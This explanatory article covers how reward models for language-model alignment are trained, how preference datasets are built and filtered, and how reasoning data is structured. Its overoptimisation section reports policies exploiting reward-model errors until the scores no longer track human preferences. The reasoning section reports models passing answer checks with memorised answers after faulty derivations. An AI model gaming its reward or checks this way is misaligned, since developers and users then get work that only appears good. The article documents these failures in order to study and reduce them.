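# Reward models for language model alignment: training data and balance across capabilities

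## What is a reward model, and how is it used?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train a language model towards the kind of responses people chose. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to summaries of Reddit posts and, in 2022, to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

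### Why open-ended answers need a learned score

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. This training objective is a poor guide to quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) observes that it doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and an unusual synonym, and that it rewards imitating bad human writing as well as good.

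For some tasks, a program can check a model's answer, for instance by comparing the solution of an equation with the known answer. No program can check in this way whether a summary is good. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only by imitation. On the better summaries from a model trained with feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

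People can say which of two summaries they prefer, but they cannot judge every response that a training run produces. A reward model is trained on a limited number of human comparisons (about 65,000 in the summarisation work) and can then score as many responses as the training run needs.

### The training loop

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the InstructGPT recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and later work has adapted it in many ways. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were good answers written by contractors. They then ran the following loop.

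1. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. Labellers rank between four and nine of these responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 *preference pairs*, each consisting of one prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.
3. The developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to score the chosen response above the rejected one. This copy is now the reward model.
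4. The policy answers some 31,000 prompts for which no human labels exist. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model where it began.

The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and go round again.

A reward model can hardly be more consistent than the people who label its training data. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers who had supplied the training data, and just under 70% accurate for labellers who had not.

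### The Bradley–Terry model

Labellers give choices and the reward model gives numbers, so step 3 needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt:

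P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and as the gap widens the probability approaches one. The score gap is thus the log odds that a labeller picks A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the labeller in fact made:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the probability of the labeller's choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. Training would also have corrected the gap more strongly, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 in the first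 case and 0.82 in the second.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss do not change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalised objective of step 4. The scores therefore have no natural zero. If a poem scores 2.0 and an answer to a tax question scores 0.5, that does not show that the poem is the better response, because the two were never compared in training. Doubling both scores, however, widens the gap to 3.0 and raises the probability to 0.95.

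A rule that knows only relative preference may suit tastes better than it suits proofs, a difficulty that returns with the data for reasoning.

### Three ways to use preferences

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This takes N times as much generation per request. Only the order of the scores matters, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. But which reward model is best depends on how it is used. The same paper proves that a model with a perfect ranking can do worse than a less accurate one when the scores are used to train a policy, because training depends on the size of the gaps between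 scores as well as their order.

Step 4 uses *policy-gradient training*. The policy samples a response and receives its score, and the algorithm then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse ones less probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far a single update can move the policy. The penalty for drift is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the policy makes its own responses than the starting model does. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy usually receives the score once, at the end of the response, but receives a penalty on each token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.25, the penalty for that token is β × ln 2, or about 0.69β. Stiennon and colleagues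 wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single style of answer and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy: r equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so in the Bradley–Terry formula it cancels, just as the added 10 did above. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

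loss = −ln σ(β × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training becomes a matter of classifying stored pairs, with no sampling from the policy along the way. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### What happens when the policy pushes too hard

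A reward model only approximates human judgement, so optimising a policy against it can lead the policy to exploit the model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for diverging from the starting policy, and had people rate the summaries. Light optimisation improved the ratings. With more optimisation, the ratings fell while the predicted quality kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

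Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and training smaller proxy models on its choices. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and about 10 for N = 60,000. The gold score followed d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, so the score rises, peaks and then declines as the divergence grows. In their set-up, a KL penalty gave no better trade-off between gold score and divergence than stopping the training early, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to the settings.

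Until recently, it was unclear how much the comparison data matter. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain point, a larger KL budget therefore doesn't help without more data, and adding data increases the gain slowly. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted the peak scores closely. Their evidence against growth in proportion to the data, or to its square root, is stronger than their evidence for the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted about as well with the smallest proxy reward model. The labels also came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so the law has yet to be tested on human preferences.

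### Kinds of reward model, and rewards that need none

The model described so far is a *scalar* reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a judgement before giving a score or a choice. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) attributes the shift towards generative models to how opaque a score is on its own. It also uses the written reasons in training, because a correct verdict can rest on a bad argument. Generative models tend to do better than scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning settings, according to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, but they are slower to run.

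A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. A process model can identify the line where a proof goes wrong, but a person or a program has to label the steps. Either kind of model can be generative. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, trains generative models to check mathematical solutions step by step and tests them on 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the errors. Liu and colleagues find that process models are often more useful than outcome models for choosing among finished solutions. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, because a policy can exploit noisy step scores.

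A *verifiable reward* comes from a check rather than a learned reward model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, the check may be a set of unit tests. To the extent that the tests are sound, the policy cannot earn the reward with an answer that only looks correct. But the check needs a known answer or a precise specification, and it usually doesn't evaluate the intermediate steps.

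Developers now use verifiable rewards for much of the training in mathematics and code, and learned reward models for the rest. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a model-based verifier for science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same split, with extra penalties for invented citations and overconfident claims.

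A controlled experiment suggests that this is more than habit. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, with PPO and no KL penalty, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. When trained on mathematics prompts with a verifier, the model scored 79.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and had a 29.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a conversation benchmark. When trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model, it scored 79.2% and 61.2%. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% in conversation. Training with a verifier still gave slightly better results on the hardest mathematics. The runs were short and the models small, so the near-tie in mathematics may not hold in the long reasoning runs of large developers. A language model judged the conversations,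 but the gap in conversation is too wide for these limitations to explain, and it persisted on a second benchmark after a correction for length and formatting.

### Two places where balance can fail

When a developer wants one model to be helpful, safe and good at reasoning, the reward model may misjudge one of these domains. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially scalar ones, become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data. Reward models also show smaller biases within the domain they were trained on. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the better version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people, and a policy trained on such scores learns to be long-winded.

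The policy may also lose a skill while its reward rises. This can happen even with a faultless reward model, because it scores only responses to the training prompts, and the reward need not fall when the policy loses a skill those prompts don't require. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made the policy worse at reading comprehension, choosing sensible continuations of a text, and translating French into English. They called this loss an *alignment tax* and greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, without reducing labellers' preference for the model. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs can show that a reward model misjudges a domain, but detecting this loss requires testing the policy itself.

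## How are preference datasets built, and what makes one good?

A preference dataset for a general assistant has to cover requests as different as fixing Python errors and writing wedding speeches. Its makers choose the prompts, get models to answer them, have a person or another model judge the answers, and throw away the judgements they don't trust. Large developers publish little about this work. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta disclosed using more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 but gave few other details. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from open datasets, whose makers describe their methods and release the labels.

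### Prompts and responses

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and deliberately included several sizes of the same model, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Models from one family write in a similar style but differ in quality, so the same style appears in both good and bad responses and is less useful to a reward model as a cue to quality.

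The choice of prompts depends on who will judge the answers. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave double weight to the most complex prompts. They removed all prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because their annotators could not judge them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filled this gap by hiring specialists: people with software engineering experience for code, people with relevant degrees for science, and fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. Of their 40,476 samples, 22% concern code, 20% are multilingual and 12% concern science and mathematics.

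The strength of the models that write the responses seems to matter less than the labels. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) split UltraFeedback's models into high-, middle- and low-scoring groups and built a 10,000-prompt dataset from each group's responses. Models trained on each of the three datasets performed about equally well overall, though this result covers only UltraFeedback and the models of that time.

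In the usual version of UltraFeedback, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the chosen response is the one with the highest overall score of four, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. The difference in quality within a pair therefore ranges from very large to almost none. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares more sophisticated ways of picking the two responses, using the original pairs as a baseline. A reward model trained on those original pairs gained 0.287 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. A policy trained on them with DPO gained only 0.036 on average over four tests, and nothing on a test of following precise instructions. A dataset that greatly improves a reward model may therefore improve a policy much less, although the two gains aren't strictly comparable because a model with no training as a judge has more room to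 improve.

### Labels from people and labels from models

GPT-4 labelled the responses in UltraFeedback. It saw all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score and giving a reason every time. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of these four scores and another on a single overall score that GPT-4 gave each response separately. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the four-aspect model agreed with people 65.2% of the time and the overall-score model 62.0%. On three other human-labelled sets, the difference was one percentage point or less. The experiment changed both whether quality was split into aspects and whether responses were scored side by side, so either might explain the advantage.

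A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores agreed with human judgements 66.8% of the time on average across the four test sets. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, but nearly all of the improvement came on the three test sets whose own training data was included in the training mixture. On the fourth, WebGPT, agreement rose by 0.1 percentage points.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues object that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, and that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. They point out that GPT-4 picks the better response in only 86.0% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. This evidence is weakened because the same paper rejects RewardBench as out of date, partly because GPT-4 supplied some of the responses marked as better, which would, if anything,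 raise GPT-4's score. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict what companies may do with GPT-4's labels.

Human preference labels may also contain position bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators of an earlier Nvidia dataset preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The effect is small compared with the position bias of language-model judges, for which the paper cites earlier estimates of between 25% and 75%.

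*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from a rival developer, compared the datasets under equal conditions by training one reward model on each of several dozen public datasets and averaging the scores over seven benchmarks. UltraFeedback scored 68.8, HelpSteer3 68.2 and HelpSteer2 63.6, so specialist human labels brought no overall advantage over GPT-4's. HelpSteer3 was better than UltraFeedback at predicting real users' preferences (65.5 against 64.4) but worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (59.6 against 61.8). UltraFeedback is also larger, which may explain some of this. The choice of base model matters too. On RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, the HelpSteer3 team scored 82.4% with a 70-billion-parameter model, while the Skywork team scored 70.4% using the same data and a model with at most 8 billion parameters.

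### Ratings or choices?

The HelpSteer2 annotators initially rated each response on its own instead of comparing responses. They scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4, and the reward model learned to predict the five ratings by minimising squared error. Such ratings show what annotators mean by a good answer. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that a reward model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse it with quality.

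The same annotators also chose between the two responses, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that these choices mostly agreed with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, a finer distinction that ratings on a five-point scale lose.

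In training, neither format clearly won. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.0 on RewardBench when it learned to predict helpfulness alone, and 92.4 with all five attributes, so the extra attributes made the reward model more informative but no more accurate. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gave 91.5. A version that also uses the strength of the preference gave 92.7:

loss = −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

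The value of m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. Training on the ratings first and then on the scaled preferences gave 93.7. Models trained with the annotators' written reasons to produce a justification before choosing scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for models trained to output only the choice. Most of these gaps are around one point on a benchmark where scores were already close to the maximum, so the safest conclusion is that collecting both ratings and preferences does no harm.

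### Agreement, before and after filtering

All the HelpSteer papers measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as ratings of 0 and 1. Annotators agreed only moderately in the raw labels.

| Label | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final dataset |
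|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness (HelpSteer2) | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 0.342 | 0.548 |
| Preference (HelpSteer2-Preference) | 0.489 | 0.878 |

For the ratings, some of the increase came from better instructions and from dismissing unreliable annotators. Much of the rest came from selection. Three to five people judged each pair of responses, and the researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. In an example from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, a pair with the preferences −3, −1, 2 and 3 is dropped because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. The researchers also left out the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. In HelpSteer2, filtering removed about half of all annotations.

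Keeping only the judgements that agree inevitably raises measured agreement. The 0.878, like the 0.890 that HelpSteer3 reports after similar filtering, measures agreement among the labels that were kept. A new annotator who judged the same responses would probably agree with those labels less often. Filtering also discards some pairs on which sensible people differ. A Bradley–Terry reward model couldn't represent such differences anyway, because it gives each response a single score. If one group prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, no three scores fit all of those preferences.

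Training on cleaner data does seem to produce better reward models, and it evidently helps most when the test also has clean answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each of four human-labelled datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The one trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has more than ten times as many pairs, scored 73.9. But on a group of older preference test sets, which the paper reports separately, the HH-RLHF model scored higher, 68.8 to 66.5.

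### Curating 40 million pairs

Careful human labelling does not scale to millions of pairs. Language models can label that many, but some errors get through. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese developer Skywork tried to combine the two methods. They collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources, wrote almost no new data, and tried to identify which labels were reliable. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models.

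In the first stage, language models label each pair with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from the answer, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Human annotators then judge a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine to check factual claims and a language model to run any code. They may consult other models, but they must make the final decision themselves. The pairs judged by humans are the *gold* data, and a larger number labeled by language models are the *silver* data. The procedure runs for eight rounds, each with the following steps.

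1. The researchers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver data and test it on the gold data.
2. For each gold pair, they calculate the probability p that the reward model assigns to the human choice. They then look through the unchecked pool for pairs with similar conversations and descriptions, and retrieve more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. For each retrieved pair, they find similar gold pairs and show these to a group of language models as worked examples. Each model answers several times, with the two responses in random order, and a vote within and then across models decides the label.

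The number of pairs retrieved in step 2, k, follows a simple rule:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The search returns more similar pairs where the reward model is weaker, so new labels concentrate there. If the model gives the response the human preferred a probability of 0.3, it has ranked the pair wrongly, and the search returns eight similar pairs. At 0.6, the ranking is correct but has low confidence, and the search returns four. At 0.95, it returns one.

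The first stage yields about a million pairs. Fewer than 20 people did the labelling over nine months. Together they made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week, or roughly 100,000 in total, for a pool of 40 million pairs. Each judgement cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

The second stage uses no new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's original label, the pair stays in without further checks. If it disagrees, language models judge the pair given gold examples, as before. A second filter uses another reward model, trained only on gold data. It keeps a pair when both this model and either the best reward model or the group of language models agree with the original label. About 26 million pairs remained. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has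 70 billion parameters.

### Which parts of the curation mattered

In an early version of the project with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the seed model, which had trained on a small filtered set. Training on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, was enough to beat the previous best open model. The scores after eight rounds of the first stage show how much the human labels contributed.

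| Treatment of the data | Seed model | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unchecked | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Checked by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Checked with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected labels turned round | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the separate components only in the first round because repeating the whole procedure would have taken too long. Labelling by language models alone added 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from chance. Showing those models similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points.

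When human annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with written descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. The annotators worked on three separate subsets of the data, and reward models trained on these subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The unaided labels may therefore not have helped, but the gain from the full protocol is far too large to be explained by differences between the subsets. This casts some doubt on HelpSteer3's rule against annotators using language models. Nvidia's specialists may need less help than a small team that has to judge every subject, but neither project tested specialists with and without the tools.

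A comparison of labelling methods offers similar evidence. When the researchers relabelled the gold pairs, language models alone matched the gold label for 75% of objective questions, people without language models for 81%, and language models guided by retrieved human examples for 93%. But people using language models had produced the gold labels, which favours any method that combines the two.

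The discarded pairs were also useful. The researchers took pairs whose labels the filters had contradicted, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added them to the 26 million, which raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6. In a random sample, people agreed with 92% of the swapped labels and 86% of the labels the filters had kept. The researchers call the benefit of swapping purely empirical and say they lacked the resources to check the swapped pairs thoroughly.

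Language models working alone may do better in future. The researchers attribute the poor result partly to the limits of the judges they used, and they could not afford the strongest reasoning models for labelling at scale. When they pooled all the project's models, including stronger ones that joined late, and used the group directly as a judge, it averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above the reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The group also recognised correct answers better than any of their reward models.

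### How far to trust the figures

The team that built the dataset reported all of these numbers. A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, but peer reviewers rarely retrain models to check reported results.

The 40 million pairs gathered from the internet may contain benchmark questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word-pieces with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for shorter runs, down to five, and had a language model examine the matches. It found no real overlap, though this kind of search can miss paraphrased questions. RewardBench 2 is less likely to overlap with the training data because it uses newly collected human prompts and came out after the early experiments. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 on it, ahead of the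 best earlier result of 82.1. This lead is much narrower than the one in the overall average, but the runner-up is a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, that judges by written criteria.

Llama-3.1-8B also performed better when trained by reinforcement learning with the new reward model, averaging 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 with Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model.

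*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, also supports the broader claim that quality matters more than volume. Nvidia trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 selected pairs, and also tried starting from a version of the same base model that had already trained on some 15 million preference pairs. That version led early on, but the ordinary one caught up and finished slightly ahead, scoring 95.2 to 94.1 on RewardBench.

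### Length, style and source as shortcuts

The training data for a reward model shows which response was chosen, but not why. The model can therefore lower its Bradley–Terry loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, whether or not that feature is relevant. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that measures only length can score the longer response higher by a fixed ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which reduces its average loss from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to 0.61.

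Length bias is hard to remove because length is partly related to quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write different kinds of responses and compare them with its normal ones. Detailed responses won more often than normal ones, and concise ones less often. But an answer repeated three times lost more often than the original. The judge was responding to the amount of information, which usually grows with length. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 70%. These experiments concern evaluation, but the same kind of judge labels training data, and its preference for detail will carry over into the preference pairs whether or not the user wanted a long answer.

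Style can mislead a reward model even more than length does. RM-Bench includes difficult pairs in which the wrong response is better presented. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly in only 42.1% of these, which is below chance, and in 88.9% of the easy pairs. Among the models trained on the curated data, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 86.5% on the difficult pairs, but the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 54.8%. Wang, Lee and colleagues also found that small reward models relied more on style than large ones did. Noisy labels may worsen this problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found in early experiments, for which they published no figures, that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on cues such as text format.

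Benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts and so hide the problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it under a heading. A reward model could identify the chosen solution from the layout alone.

A reward model can also learn a shortcut from who wrote each response. If a stronger model usually writes the chosen response and a weaker one the rejected response, the reward model can learn to reward the stronger model's style even when the answer is bad. Of Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000 pairs, about 10,000 come from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, with ties removed. For the rest, Wang, Lee and colleagues countered this shortcut by having the stronger model write the rejected response, following a 2024 idea from Park and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 first rewrites a prompt so that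 it is slightly off-topic. A newer, stronger version of the model answers the rewritten prompt, and this fluent but off-topic answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt. The older, weaker version supplies the chosen response. To score such a pair correctly, a reward model has to check whether the response addresses the question.

The bad response has to be nearly good, or the pair is too easy to teach the reward model anything. The researchers also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work. They don't compare reward models trained with and without the reversed pairs, so how much these pairs contribute is unknown. The pairs can hardly replace ordinary data. In the Skywork team's comparison, a reward model trained only on the dataset by Park and colleagues averaged 57.9, more than ten points below one trained on UltraFeedback. Pairs for mathematics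 and code, such as those in UltraInteract, need a different construction because a proof with a false step stays on topic throughout, unlike an answer to the wrong question.

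## How is preference data structured for reasoning?

When a mathematics or coding problem comes with a known solution or a set of tests, a program can mark each answer right or wrong. A right answer and a wrong one then form a preference pair, without anyone having to say which they like better. These labels are cheap and don't depend on an annotator's taste. They also carry more information than an ordinary preference because each answer is classified on its own, whereas someone who prefers one wedding speech to another may think both are poor.

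A solution with bad reasoning can still pass a check of its final answer. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that models sometimes memorised an answer and gave it after a faulty derivation. The researchers therefore discarded solutions in which the code had failed just before the model produced the right answer.

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built UltraInteract, a dataset of right and wrong attempts at reasoning problems. They drew on 12 existing problem collections in mathematics, programming and logic, all but one with answers or tests, and selected problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. They used the dataset to train a reward model and Eurus, a family of open reasoning models.

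### Growing a preference tree

UltraInteract arranges the attempts at each problem as a *preference tree*, with the problem at the root and the attempts as nodes. For example, the root could be the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47.

1. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo by default, splits the problem into parts: count the multiples of 3, count the multiples of 5, combine the counts. It then solves the parts in marked steps, in text or in Python.
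2. A Python interpreter runs the code and returns the output, along with a verdict on the answer. Suppose the code adds 33 and 20 and prints 53. The verdict is "incorrect".
3. GPT-4, which has the reference answer, writes a critique. It might point out that 15 and 30 appear in both lists.
4. The researchers pair this incorrect attempt with a correct one, sampled separately, that reaches 47. The prompt for this pair is the problem alone.
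5. The correct attempt ends its branch, and the incorrect one continues. The model now sees the problem, its failed attempt, the output and the critique, and tries again. Suppose it subtracts the multiples of 15 but stops the list at 75, missing 90, and gets 48. Paired with a correct second attempt, this makes a second preference pair, whose prompt includes everything from the first turn.

The process runs for at most five turns. A full tree is a chain of failed attempts, each paired with a correct answer. Unlike comparisons of first attempts, the later pairs can teach a model to use error messages and criticism.

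For each problem, the researchers sample 20 attempts and randomly keep one of the correct ones. If none is correct, they repeat this up to three times with increasingly strong and expensive models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. If that fails too, they show a model the reference solution and have it write out the reasoning. For programming problems, they give the model the full reference code, and it adds steps and explanations. For mathematics without code, they blank out the numbers in the answer so that the model can't copy it. This last step isn't possible for datasets that give only final answers, so some incorrect attempts are never paired with a correct one.

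The finished UltraInteract dataset has 85,918 problems and 219,819 pairs, of which about 113,000 concern mathematics, 97,000 code and only 10,000 logic. Most trees are small. Of the 72,583 problems that involved an interpreter or critic, 53% ended at the first turn and 21% ran to the fifth. Nearly half the pairs are ordinary single-turn pairs from another 13,335 problems with no interaction. These are mostly programming problems, for which the researchers sampled extra correct attempts to cover several reference solutions.

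This construction also lets a reward model take the shortcut described earlier, judging an answer by which model wrote it. By default, the correct attempts come from GPT-3.5 Turbo or, for harder problems, GPT-4 Turbo. Each incorrect attempt comes from one of four open models, picked at random. Yuan and colleagues removed attempts with Python syntax errors, which eliminates one superficial cue, but they didn't test how much their reward model relies on the source of an answer.

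### Adding an absolute score

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, it is the same for a correct attempt at −1 and an incorrect one at −4 as for scores of 2 and −1. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is harmless in conversation, where many answers are acceptable and preference is relative anyway, but not in reasoning, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For the pairs from UltraInteract, they therefore added two terms to the loss:

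loss = −ln σ(r(correct) − r(incorrect)) − ln σ(r(correct)) − ln σ(−r(incorrect))

The last two terms push the score of the correct attempt up and that of the incorrect attempt down, whatever the gap.

| Scores (correct, incorrect) | Bradley–Terry loss | Added terms |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −4 | 0.049 | 1.33 |
| 2, −1 | 0.049 | 0.44 |

In the first row, nearly all of the 1.33 comes from giving a correct attempt a negative score.

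The added terms are the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with σ(r) as the probability that the attempt is correct. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common way to train outcome reward models on right-or-wrong labels. It gives the scores a natural zero, which the Bradley–Terry model lacks, because a positive score now means the attempt is more likely right than wrong. Scores can then be compared across problems, at least where problems have right answers.

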